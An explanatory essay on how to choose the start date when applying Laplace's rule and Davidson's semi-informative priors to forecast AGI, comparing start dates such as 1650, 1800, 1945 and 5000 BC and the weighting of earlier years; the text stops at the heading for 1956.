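# Choosing the start date for base-rate forecasts of AGI

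## How a record of failures becomes a forecast

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's March 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Forecasters can estimate when AGI will arrive by studying what present systems can do, how fast they improve, and how much computation the task might need. They can also start with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened, before looking at the details of the case. To do this for AGI, they treat each period of research as a trial that might have succeeded, count the failures, and work out what a record of that length implies for the years ahead.

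A forecaster has to choose when to start counting failures to build AGI. The usual choice is 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most accounts treat as the founding of AI as a field. Other dates are possible, some thousands of years earlier. The start date determines how many failures are in the record, but how much this changes the forecast depends on the formula that converts the record into a probability.

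When events of the relevant kind have already happened, a forecast can use their frequency, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Davidson reports that the research project AI Impacts studied how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. The same calculation gives AGI a probability of zero, because nobody has built it yet. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out that this method gives zero for every technology that nobody has invented yet. It would also have given zero after a single year of trying, when the lack of success was very weak evidence.

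### The sunrise problem

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the reverse of this problem. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far, and you want to estimate the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100%, even after three days.

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown probability p of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then shifts belief towards the values of p that made each observation more probable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives Laplace's rule of succession for the general case, in which the chance that the next trial succeeds after s successes in n trials is (s+1)/(n+2).

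If the chance of success on each trial is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1−p)^n, which averages to 1/(n+1) over all values of p from 0 to 1. The chance of n failures followed by a success is (1−p)^n × p, which averages to 1/((n+1)(n+2)). Dividing the second average by the first gives 1/(n+2), the chance of success on the next trial given that all n so far have failed.

It is easier to remember if you imagine two observations before the record begins, one success and one failure, and then count frequencies as usual. After n real failures, there is one success among n+2 observations. Davidson calls the two imagined observations "virtual observations" and believes the idea goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. They represent the initial belief about p rather than real events.

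Laplace took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 sunrises, and calculated a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun would not rise the next day. Critics called the figure absurd, but according to Rathmanner and Hutter, many of them ignored Laplace's note that the rule applies only to someone who knows nothing else about why the sun rises. Rathmanner and Hutter also recount a later objection, that the rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an eighty-year-old man an 81/82 chance. The rule does give those numbers, but only for someone who knows nothing about aging, and the years of one life are hardly independent trials anyway. The rule is therefore only as good as the claim to know nothing beyond the count, and that claim is also doubtful for AGI.

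### Laplace's rule from 1956

Take a calendar year as the trial and 1956 as the start. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of research and no AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. (Epoch AI counted one year further and got 1/67 for 2022.)

Davidson wanted the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He chose that year because Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had written in 2016 that he put more than 10% on transformative AI within twenty years, and a common date made the two estimates easy to compare. Sixteen more trials fit in between. The chance that all of them fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which comes to 65/81, or about 0.8. That leaves 20% for success. (Davidson's own product runs on to 81/82, one factor too many, but the rounded answer is the same.)

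The rule gives implausible forecasts when applied from the start of AI research, before there were any failures to count, even though 20% may not sound outlandish. In 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Anyone could have rejected those forecasts at the time without knowing about AI, because highly ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

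The early error also inflates the later forecast. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is the run of failures so far, but a sensible person would have had doubts before the first failure. Including those doubts from the start lowers the figure for 2036 too.

Davidson also found that the forecast from Laplace's rule depends on the length of a trial. Two-year trials would have given 83% for the first ten years, and monthly trials 99%. The rule assigns 50% to the first trial however long it is, so dividing the same decade into shorter trials raises the probability of success. Switching to the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance about p, hardly helps, since it still gives 82% for the first decade.

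### Davidson's question and his four inputs

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year this person learns only how many people have worked on AI, how much computation they have used, and that AGI does not yet exist. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI being developed by some later year.

The isolated forecaster may use common sense and the history of technology, including the fact that scientific fields have often reached the goals they set themselves. The forecaster may not use news of what AI programs can do, the opinions of AI researchers, or any estimate of how close the field is to AGI. This is a severe restriction, and Davidson does not claim that the result is a complete view. He calls it a semi-informative prior, a starting probability that uses slightly more information than Laplace's assumption of total ignorance and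 that other evidence can then raise or lower.

The forecast depends on four choices. The start date, which Davidson calls the regime start-time, is the date before which failure to build AGI is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. He mostly uses 1956 because he takes serious research to have begun then. The trial definition sets what counts as one opportunity to succeed, which can be a calendar year, a 1% rise in researchers' total years of work, or a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial after the start date. The fourth choice is the number of virtual successes; the fewer there are, the faster failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule, applied from 1956, is the special case with yearly trials, a first-trial probability of one half and one virtual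 success.

### The formula

If a forecast starts with one virtual success and B virtual failures, the probability of success on the first trial is 1/(B+1), since one of the B+1 virtual observations is a success. After n real failures, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(B+n+1), and the probability of another failure is (B+n)/(B+n+1).

Now suppose m further trials lie ahead. The chance that every one of them fails is

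(B+n)/(B+n+1) × (B+n+1)/(B+n+2) × … × (B+n+m−1)/(B+n+m).

Each denominator cancels against the next numerator. Only the first numerator and the last denominator survive, which leaves (B+n)/(B+n+m), and the chance of at least one success is one minus this:

chance of AGI within the next m trials = m/(B+n+m).

B is the initial median, the number of trials by which success looked 50% likely before anyone had tried. At the start n is zero, so when m equals B the fraction is B/(B+B), or one half.

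Laplace's rule has B = 1. With 64 failures and 16 trials to come, the fraction is 16/(1+64+16) = 16/81, the same 20% as before. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability for yearly trials is 1/300, so B = 299, and the forecast is 16/(299+64+16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Both calculations use the same record of failures, but the second forecast is nearly four-fifths lower because it assumes that, as of 1956, AGI had an even chance of arriving within about three centuries, while Laplace's rule assumes an even chance within a year.

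The formula also gives the same forecast for monthly and yearly trials, provided that the forecaster chooses B in units of time. Switching from years to months then multiplies B, n and m by twelve, which leaves the fraction unchanged. Laplace's rule gives different forecasts because it holds B at 1 whatever the unit. In practice the difference matters only in the early years. By 2020 monthly trials would have given 192/(1+768+192), which rounds to the same 20% as yearly trials, because a B of 1 is small compared with either 768 monthly failures or 64 yearly ones.

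### Where 1/300 comes from

The forecast now depends on B, which can't be measured directly. Davidson instead estimated first-trial probabilities based on four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

He put most trust in ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. His list of eleven successes had a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list omits projects that failed, he tried to allow for them with a conservative estimate of 1/300, which by the formula means a 25% chance of success within the first hundred years of effort (100/399). His optimistic estimate was 1/50, or about even odds within fifty years. He thought it hard to justify anything below 1/3000, which means about a 3% chance of success in a century of sustained work.

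The other reference classes mostly keep the estimate low. Davidson reasoned that his method would be flawed if, when applied to every transformative technology scientists were pursuing in 2020, it predicted that a large number would arrive within a decade. He therefore set a ceiling of about 1/100 on the yearly chance of AGI. He the capped it at 1/130 using a second class, technologies that have transformed work and society, because these are so rare, with perhaps two in all of history. The mathematical conjectures gave 1/170. They have the best data of the four classes, but he considered them the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

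From these arguments, Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. (Epoch AI's guide gives the central value as 4%, which appears to be a mistake, since 4% is the resulting forecast for 2036.) At the ends of the range, the formula gives 16/1079, or 1.5%, and 16/179, or 8.9%. Davidson calls each of the arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more, which seems right. The range is best read as the set of initial beliefs that remain plausible after a comparison with other technologies, and it excludes Laplace's value of 1/2 by a wide margin.

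A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability of success, and called the approach useless. Davidson's report contains a partial answer. Forecasters can do without trials and treat the inputs as a direct statement of belief about how much time or effort AGI will take in total. They can then choose the inputs by asking what chance of success seems right for the first fifty or hundred years, without needing an opinion about 1957 in particular.

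The remaining objection is that the chance of success surely was not the same in every year. Davidson grants this. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that early success is nearly impossible, and set it to give the same chance of AGI within a hundred years as the simple model. After about fifty years of failure, the two models gave yearly chances within a factor of two of each other. This result depends on not knowing how many steps are left. The isolated forecaster doesn't know this, but a forecaster who did would have a good reason to drop the simple model.

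### Other numbers of virtual successes

The neat cancellation needs exactly one virtual success. In general, write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. There are then v successes among vN virtual observations, and n failures bring the total to vN+n. The chance of success on the next trial is v/(vN+n), or, dividing through by v,

1/(N+n/v).

With v = 1 and N = B+1 this is the expression from before. With v = 0.5 every failure counts double, and with v = 10 it takes ten failures to do the work of one. Davidson chose his preferred value by looking at how far a run of failures would move someone who began with a yearly chance of 1/100:

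| Virtual successes | Next-year chance after 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

A fall to 1/600 seemed to him far too steep, because fifty years of failure wouldn't greatly surprise someone who expected one success in a hundred years. But a century without success should lower the estimate further than 1/110, because it would happen only about 37% of the time if the true chance were 1/100 a year. He favours values between 0.5 and 1 and generally uses 1. For yearly trials from 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, changing the value from 1 to 0.5 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

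### Where the start date enters

The start date enters both formulas only through n, the number of failures. Future trials do not depend on it, and the forecaster sets the first-trial probability and the virtual successes separately. An earlier start date adds failures, which lowers the forecast.

B and n affect the forecast only through their sum. Davidson gives the example of two people, each with one virtual success. One starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and sees ten failures, while the other starts with 1/20 and sees none. Both now give the next trial a 1/20 chance of success, and both will respond to further failures in the same way. Counting ten more years of failure therefore has the same effect as having believed from the outset that AGI would take ten years longer. Those ten years matter much more under Laplace's rule, where they add 12% to a denominator of 81, than under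 Davidson's central value, where they add less than 3% to a denominator of 379.

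## When a past failure carries no information

Choosing a start date means deciding which years to include in n, the count of failed trials. Nobody built AGI in 1957, 1457 or 3000 BC, yet almost every forecaster counts the 1957 failure and ignores the earlier ones. We can use Bayes' theorem to justify this choice and to find where the justification no longer holds.

### Failures and likelihoods

Suppose a forecaster considers only two hypotheses about how hard AGI is today and thinks them equally likely. A year of research has a 1/50 chance of producing AGI on the optimistic hypothesis and a 1/1000 chance on the pessimistic one. A year then passes without AGI, which had a probability of 98% on the optimistic hypothesis and 99.9% on the pessimistic one. Using Bayes' theorem, the forecaster reweights the hypotheses in proportion to these probabilities, so belief in the optimistic hypothesis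 falls from 50% to 49.5%.

After each failed trial, Davidson's model multiplies the weight on every possible value x of the annual chance of AGI by 1 − x, according to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition of his report.

A single failure hardly changes the forecast, but 64 in a row roughly halve it. The chance of 64 straight failures is 0.98^64, or 27%, under the optimistic hypothesis and 0.999^64, or 94%, under the pessimistic one. The probability of the optimistic hypothesis therefore falls to 0.274/(0.274 + 0.938), or about 23%. Averaged over the two hypotheses, the chance of AGI in the next year drops from 1.05% to 0.53%.

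The forecaster's estimate moved only because failure had a 98% probability on one hypothesis and a 99.9% probability on the other. If failure had been equally probable on both, the forecaster would still be at 50% after 64 years, or after any other number of years. A failure is therefore evidence about present difficulty only if it was more probable on some hypotheses about present difficulty than on others. A year in which failure was certain on all of them has zero weight and shouldn't be counted in n.

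The forecaster wants to know the chance of developing AGI in the coming years, under the conditions of those years. A failure in 1457 could be excellent evidence about how hard AGI was in 1457 and still be useless for estimating that chance.

### Events that could not yet happen

The Gherkin, a London office tower, was finished in 2003. By the end of 2025 it had stood for 22 years, so Laplace's rule gave a 1/24 chance that it would collapse in 2026. (That is far too high, for the same reason that the rule's estimates for AGI are too high, but only the comparison between start dates matters here.) Someone who started counting in 1903 would have 122 years without a collapse and would get 1/124. The extra century cuts the estimate by about four-fifths, even though the tower didn't exist during it. The Gherkin could not have collapsed in 1950 whether its design was good or bad, so the absence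 of a collapse that year is no evidence about how safe it is.

A war between two nuclear powers was impossible until 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country to test a nuclear bomb. The absence of such a war in 1930 was therefore certain, and it is no evidence about the risk in later years. The start date also depends on how the forecaster words the event. If the event is any use of a nuclear weapon in war, one nuclear power is enough, so counting starts in 1945. The event then occurs in the first year of the record, because the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

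The rate at which the strongest powers fought each other before 1949 is still a reasonable guide to the chance of war in the first year after both sides had nuclear weapons. The forecaster should use that history to set the first-trial probability, which is the initial belief, and should not count it again in n.

*Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of a forecasting course, applies its version of Laplace's rule to events that have had opportunities to occur but never have. If someone is late to their first two meetings, the chapter puts the chance that they will be on time for the third at 25%. The calculation counts those two failures but not the mornings without a meeting, when the person had no opportunity to be on time.

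AGI forecasts have no clear starting point like a tower's completion date, so leaving out early years needs more argument. Forecasters can argue that nobody was trying, that success was impossible with the means available, or that the early process was too different from today's to be informative.

### Nobody was trying

When nobody attempts something, it doesn't happen, whether it is easy or hard. Davidson accounts for this by defining a trial as a calendar year of sustained research, so a year without research contains no trial. Even after 1956, if the whole field had shut down for a decade, that decade would have added nothing to n.

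A past failure to reach a goal carries no information if nobody was trying to reach it and it can be reached only by trying. But if AGI were easy enough, somebody might have built it by accident while working on something else, so the absence of such an accident is slight evidence that AGI isn't that easy. The evidence is slight because even someone who gives a year of serious research a 1/50 chance of producing AGI would put the chance of an accident far lower.

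Perhaps people in earlier centuries didn't try because the goal looked hopeless. Their lack of effort would then be evidence of how hard the goal is, but mostly of how hard it was in their time, because they could judge it only with the tools they had.

A bigger problem is that the amount of research effort varies. Davidson considers the objection that AI in 1956 was a new branch of computer science and possibly a passing fad, hardly a serious field on a par with physics or chemistry. He answers it by supposing that his isolated forecaster also learns, in 1956, that AI will become a serious field that keeps AGI as a central aim. This makes the thought experiment consistent, but few researchers worked on AI in 1957, so counting that year as a full trial may be too generous.

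### Success was impossible with the means available

People can also work hard using a method that cannot work. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold by chemical means, but chemical reactions cannot change one element into another. Their failure was certain, so it is not evidence of how difficult the task is with a particle accelerator.

Davidson uses alchemy to show how his method adapts to other projects. He would give it a much earlier start date than AGI and perhaps a much higher initial probability of being impossible. The early start makes sense for a forecaster who knows only that people tried and failed. Someone who knows why chemistry could not work, and wants a forecast for nuclear methods, should exclude the centuries of alchemy. The alchemists could not have discounted their own failures this way. They had no independent grounds for thinking their method hopeless,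 so each failed attempt gave them a reason to suspect that it was.

For AGI, the missing resource is usually computing power. Davidson considers a "brain debugging" hypothesis that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find its faults. If that is right, no project that used less computation could have succeeded, so forecasters can't start counting failures until somebody uses that much. He calls this and similar hypotheses highly speculative.

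The argument from impossibility is easy to overuse because it requires success to have been impossible on every hypothesis the forecaster takes seriously. Suppose the forecaster gives some weight to the idea that AGI needs a clever program but very little computation. The computers of the 1960s might then have been enough, so decades of failure are evidence against that idea. They make it less probable but don't change the relative weights of hypotheses on which AGI needs more computation than was available.

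Success can also be impossible because too little time has passed. Davidson concedes that researchers would never have developed AGI in the first three years of effort. One rough fix he suggests is to move the start date from 1956 to a year by which they might have succeeded. The forecast then leaves out the years in between, even though people were working on AGI during them.

### The process was different

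Perhaps early researchers were trying to build AGI, and might have succeeded, but used such different methods that their difficulties have little to do with today's. This may be true of the programmers who wrote rules of reasoning by hand, since researchers now train networks on large amounts of data.

*Base Rates and Reference Classes* uses an example from outside technology to discuss whether the Quasi-War, an undeclared naval war between France and the United States from 1798 to 1800, should influence an estimate of the chance of a military conflict between them in the next year. The case for leaving out the 1790s is that a quarrel between a young republic and revolutionary France has little bearing on two nuclear-armed allies. War was clearly possible then, since both countries had ships and were willing to use them, so the decade can't be excluded on the ground that it wasn't.

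How much past failures tell us about the present process depends on how strongly its difficulty correlates with that of the old one. Suppose each process has an annual chance of success of either 1/50 or 1/1000, with both equally likely. With probability r, the present process has the same annual chance as the old one, and otherwise its chance is drawn independently, so the correlation between the two is r. After 64 years of failure, the probability that the old process was the easier kind falls from 50% to 23%, a drop of 27 percentage points. The probability that the present process is the easier kind falls by only 27r percentage points.

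| Correlation between old and present difficulty | Belief in 1/50 today, after 64 old failures | After 140 old failures | After an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 28% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 46% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Failures of an old method count in full against a new one when the correlation between the two methods' difficulty is 1, and they carry no information only when it is zero. A change of method therefore isn't enough to justify ignoring them. The methods would have to differ so much that knowing how hard one is tells you nothing about how hard the other is. That is hard to believe of two methods for building AGI, since both have to reproduce the same human abilities, and if those abilities are very intricate, they will probably be hard to reproduce with either method.

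The right-hand column matters for long records. If the correlation is 0.1, even millions of old failures can't bring belief in the optimistic hypothesis below 45%.

The commenter on Epoch AI's guide who rejected the idea of a "first trial" also denied that such a trial has any relation to the success of future ones. If no trial bears on any other, the failures since 1956 are as uninformative as the earlier ones, and none of them can lower the forecast. The objection would therefore make AGI look somewhat more likely. In Davidson's calculation of this limiting case, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 5.2% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 4.2% when failures count, and a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 15%, compared with 8.9%.

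Appeals to a different process have two other weaknesses. Davidson's isolated forecaster is told nothing about research methods, so could not know that the process had changed. And anyone who does know the history can always find some difference between then and now. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* warns about this freedom, using the example of an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. The article put him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president", and no member of that class had ever won. The chapter recommends using the simplest classes available, or averaging over many ways of drawing them. The same advice applies to a forecaster who finds a reason to discard fifty inconvenient years.

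### Small weights over many years

Davidson's definition of the start date allows earlier failures to carry very little information. That information hardly matters over a few decades, but it can add up over several thousand years.

Suppose that an ancient year counts as one-fiftieth of a modern year of research, a weight of 0.02. The weight enters the calculation as an exponent, so a failure in an ancient year multiplies belief in an annual chance x by (1 − x)^0.02 instead of 1 − x. This is nearly the same as dividing the annual chance by fifty, from 1/50 to 1/2,500 on the optimistic hypothesis and from 1/1,000 to 1/50,000 on the pessimistic one. One such failure lowers belief in the optimistic hypothesis from 50% to 49.99%, a negligible change.

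One such year carries almost no information, but 7,000 of them add up to 140 full trials. The chance of 140 failures in a row is 5.9% on the optimistic hypothesis and 86.9% on the pessimistic one. Belief in the optimistic hypothesis therefore falls to about 6%, which is lower than 64 years of full research would bring it.

| Record of failures | Equivalent full trials | Belief in 1/50 | Chance of AGI in the next year |
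|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any number at zero weight | 0 | 50% | 1.05% |
| 64 years at full weight | 64 | 23% | 0.53% |
| 7,000 years at weight 0.02 | 140 | 6% | 0.22% |
| Both | 204 | 2% | 0.14% |

The forecaster can safely ignore the 7,000 years only if each year has a far smaller weight. Those years can count as at most about two full trials in total, or roughly 1/3,400 of a trial per year, if belief in the optimistic hypothesis is to stay at 49% or more.

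The weight scales the chance of success down in the same proportion on both hypotheses, which assumes that ancient and present difficulty are perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the same 140 trials would leave belief in the optimistic hypothesis at 46%. Failures at the same task add up as evidence over millennia, even if the chance of success was always small, but failures at a nearly unrelated task soon stop mattering. A forecaster therefore has to decide which kind the ancient failures were before adding up thousands of them.

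### Counting from 5000 BC

Davidson considers someone who would start the count in 5000 BC. This person argues that people have tried to automate parts of their work since societies began, and that AGI would automate all of it, so people have always been pursuing the same goal as AI researchers. Counting one full trial a year from that date adds nearly 7,000 failures and cuts the forecast for 2036 to a small fraction of 1%.

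Flight shows how badly such a count can go wrong. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested comparing AGI with technologies that took a long time to get from first idea to working machine, such as flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. If the count starts in 400 BC, there had been 2,301 years without success by the end of 1902. Laplace's rule would then have given a chance of 10/2312, or 0.4%, that anyone would fly within ten years, but the Wright brothers flew in December 1903.

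One success picked with hindsight is weak evidence. The reviewers also suggested a class of very hard ancient ambitions, including immortality and teleportation, for which a long record of failure has so far been a good predictor of further failure. Davidson was unsure what first-trial probabilities to draw from these comparisons.

Davidson replies to the 5000 BC argument by granting that people were trying but disputing how much each year should count. Technology advances much faster now than in antiquity. He says this holds on every measure he knows of, including productivity, output per person and the productivity of land, even though earlier generations may have made most of the easy discoveries. The chance of building AGI in a given year must then be higher now too, so a count that treats 3000 BC like 1990 gives the ancient failures too much weight.

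He therefore gives each year a weight and tries three ways of setting it:

- World population in that year, because twice as many people should make twice as much technological progress.
- The percentage growth of world output in that year, which he considers a better indicator of technological progress but harder to measure for ancient times.
- The percentage growth of French GDP per person, as a measure of technological progress in the leading countries. He chose France because data exist and because it was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times.

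In each case he scales the weights so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial, which keeps the modern record at 64 trials. The weights of all earlier years add up to the number of trials before 1956, which is included in n. For example, with population weights and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the forecast is 16/(99 + 64 + 168 + 16) = 16/347, or 4.6%.

| Weights for the years before 1956 | Trials they add | Forecast for 2036 if the first-trial probability is 1/2 | If it is 1/100 | If it is 1/300 | If it is 1/1000 |
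|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (counting starts in 1956) | 0 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| French GDP per person | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| World population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| World economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |

An average year before 1956 counts as between 0.02 and 0.03 of a modern year, so the weight of 0.02 in the earlier example was realistic. When years are weighted by growth, a doubling of world output adds about the same number of trials whether it takes twenty years or two thousand, because small yearly growth rates add up to roughly the logarithm of total growth.

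Davidson concludes that starting in 5000 BC gives a forecast between 1% and 7% whatever the first-trial probability, or between 1% and 5% with half a virtual success. Anyone who finds the early start plausible should avoid the top of Davidson's usual range, but has no reason to forecast a probability near zero.

The same adjustment is possible without moving the start date at all. With French weights, starting in 5000 BC at 1/100 gives exactly the same forecasts as starting in 1956 at 1/239, because the 139 earlier failures simply join the 100 in the denominator. (Davidson's general formula for this, in a footnote, multiplies the earlier failures by the number of virtual successes. It should divide by that number, as in 1/(N+n/v). With one virtual success the two agree.)

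### General progress or the chance of AGI

Davidson's weights measure how fast the world as a whole was advancing, but the forecaster needs to know how likely somebody was to build AGI in a given year, compared with a typical year after 1956.

When Davidson discusses trials based on research effort and computation, he points out that there were no AI researchers or digital computers before 1940. He treats this as a reason to doubt very early start dates for those trials, but it applies just as well to calendar years. AGI, as he defines it, consists of computer programs, so the chance that somebody would produce it in 1850 was practically zero, however hard it is now. The failure to produce it that year is therefore almost no evidence about its difficulty. Yet all three measures give positive weight to 1850, when the world's population and economy were both growing.

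Starting the weighted count in 5000 BC greatly overstates the chance that AGI would arrive before 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of success within the first n trials is n/(99 + n), which gives 58%, 63% and 69% for 139, 168 and 220 trials. Anyone who uses these inputs must therefore think that AGI was more likely than not to arrive before the Dartmouth workshop. Even with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance is between 32% and 42%. The failure of this prediction then lowers the forecast for 2036, even though nobody who knew that AGI would need a computer should have made the prediction.

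Slow progress in 3000 BC did delay AGI, because AGI needs computers, computers need electronics, and the chain goes back to writing and metalwork. This is the best defence of the weights, but the delay is evidence about steps that people have already completed. It is relevant to the remaining steps only if their difficulty is correlated with that of the earlier ones, and the time people took to develop metalwork seems unlikely to be much of a guide to how hard it is to program a computer to reason. If the correlation is low, thousands of years of slow progress can shift the forecast only a little, but in the weighted count their effect keeps growing with the sum of their weights.

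Forecasters also risk counting the same evidence twice. Davidson's first-trial probabilities come partly from ambitious technologies that serious fields set out to build. People in antiquity lacked those technologies too, and the median completion time on his list was still 75 years. Technologies in this class are normally absent for a long time before anyone tries to build them, so AGI's long absence is no reason to expect it to take longer than the others. A forecaster who takes 1/300 from the comparison should apply it in 1956 and make no adjustment for earlier years. If the same forecaster started in 5000 BC with French weights, they would need to begin at 1/161 to reach 1/300 by 1956, and the forecast for 2036 would be 4.2% either way.

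Each measure also has faults. Population weights count every farmer as a contributor to AGI. World output grows with more workers or more farmland, even if technology does not improve. Davidson expects French GDP per person to understate ancient progress, because better techniques often led to more people rather than richer ones, so the true count by that standard would be above 139. The three totals lie within a factor of 1.6 of one another, which is mildly reassuring, but they would also agree if general progress were the wrong thing to measure. If the proper weight before 1940 is close to zero, all three are much too high.

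The weighted counts are more useful as a limit on how far ancient failures can lower the forecast. A start date of 5000 BC, with the measure that produces the most trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, still gives 2.7% for 2036. The likelihood argument removes most of those trials, because for most of the period nobody had the means to build a thinking machine or was trying to. It doesn't settle whether to count the last few centuries before 1956, when philosophers began to describe reasoning as a kind of calculation and engineers eventually built machines that could calculate.

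## The proposed start dates and the case for each

Besides 5000 BC, Davidson considers five start dates. He uses 1956 for most of his calculations, gives one-line reasons for 1650, 1945 and 2000, and tests 1800 in a table without arguing for it. The other arguments for and against each date come from the history of the subject. If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, there will have been 376 yearly failures counting from 1650, 226 from 1800, 81 from 1945, 70 from 1956 and 26 from 2000.

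### 1650: reasoning as calculation

Davidson includes 1650 because around then philosophers began to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that reasoning is a kind of reckoning, in which people add and subtract the consequences of names. From the 1660s Gottfried Leibniz planned a symbolic language that would let people settle disputes by calculating, and he built a machine that could multiply.

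The argument for counting from 1650 is that the first AI researchers took over an older project of reducing thought to rules. John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth workshop, included Leibniz in the prehistory of AI in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a note written from memory, and credited him with wanting a mathematical logic that could solve non-mathematical human problems by calculation. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) suggested that people may do much of their thinking by handling words under rules of inference and guesswork, which is close to what Leibniz believed. If able people spent three centuries on this project and didn't finish, the task is probably hard.

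But AGI consists of computer programs, and no machine in 1650 could run one. Even if Leibniz had perfected his logic, he could not have built AGI, so its absence in 1700 is not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Recording those centuries as failures is also misleading, because logicians did much of what Leibniz had hoped to do. George Boole published an algebra of logic in 1847, and Gottlob Frege published a far more powerful system in 1879. A forecaster could ask how long formal logic took to develop, but people have already completed that step.

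The choice of 1650 is also fairly arbitrary. Aristotle used letters to stand for terms in his theory of the syllogism in the fourth century BC, and around 1300 Ramon Llull designed paper wheels for combining concepts mechanically. Someone who counts every attempt to put reasoning into symbols should start with Aristotle, about two thousand years before 1650.

### 1800: machines that replace labour

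Davidson labels 1800 "industrial revolution" and says no more about it. It appears only in an early table that shows how far each input can move the forecast from Laplace's rule, and he warns readers not to trust the values there. (In the same table he dates the Dartmouth conference to 1954, presumably by mistake.)

A case for 1800 can rest on one of the reference classes that reviewers suggested, which treats AGI as the point at which machines have automated 90% of present-day jobs. On that view, AGI is the late stage of a process that began when factory owners first replaced workers with machines in large numbers. The motive has stayed much the same, because an employer gains from any machine that does a job for less than a person would charge.

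The first design for a general-purpose computer also dates from the early nineteenth century. Charles Babbage worked on his Analytical Engine from the 1830s, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on what such a machine could and could not do. McCarthy thought Babbage and Lovelace had some ideas about AI but were held back because Babbage never got his computer built. Davidson's reviewers also suggested the gap of about a century between Babbage and Alan Turing as an example of how long a technology can take to get from first idea to working machine.

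The problem with starting in 1800 is that hardly any of the people who automated work were trying to automate thought. Power looms replaced weavers' manual work, and there was no reason to expect better looms to lead to a machine that could reason. Also, if AGI is the end of a long process of automation, the two centuries since 1800 contain a great deal of progress. Counting each year as a failed trial would ignore that progress, so a forecaster should instead measure how fast the automated share of work has grown.

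Babbage's case fits the start date slightly better, since he wanted a machine for mental work. But he was almost alone, and he failed because he lacked money and accurately made parts. His failure is evidence about how hard it was to build a computer in the 1840s, but it has very little to do with how hard it is to program one to think.

### 1945: the first digital computer

Davidson gives 1945 as the date of the first digital computer. At the end of that year, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished ENIAC, an electronic machine for calculating artillery tables. Historians could defend other dates. Konrad Zuse had a programmable machine working in Berlin in 1941, British codebreakers were using the electronic Colossus by early 1944, and a team in Manchester ran the first program stored in electronic memory in 1948. Moving the start date within this range changes the count of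 years by at most seven.

The argument for 1945 is fairly strong. Nobody could have built AGI before computers existed. Success was at least conceivable once they did, so each year without it is evidence about how hard the remaining task is. McCarthy recalled that, around the Second World War, electronics and control systems inspired many more people to think about intelligent machines.

It is harder to find anyone who was trying to build AGI in 1946. McCarthy credited a 1950 paper by Turing with the first proposal to use stored-program computers for AI. (Turing had also written a report on intelligent machinery in 1948, but it remained unpublished for twenty years.) The few existing computers were used for work on ballistics, weapons design and codes, and ENIAC's working memory held only twenty ten-digit numbers.

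In the late 1940s, people had computers, but almost nobody used them to attempt AGI. Starting in 1945 instead of 1956 adds eleven failures, perhaps half of them from years of almost no effort. The difference is small enough that the choice between the two dates doesn't matter much.

### 1956: the Dartmouth proposal and workshop

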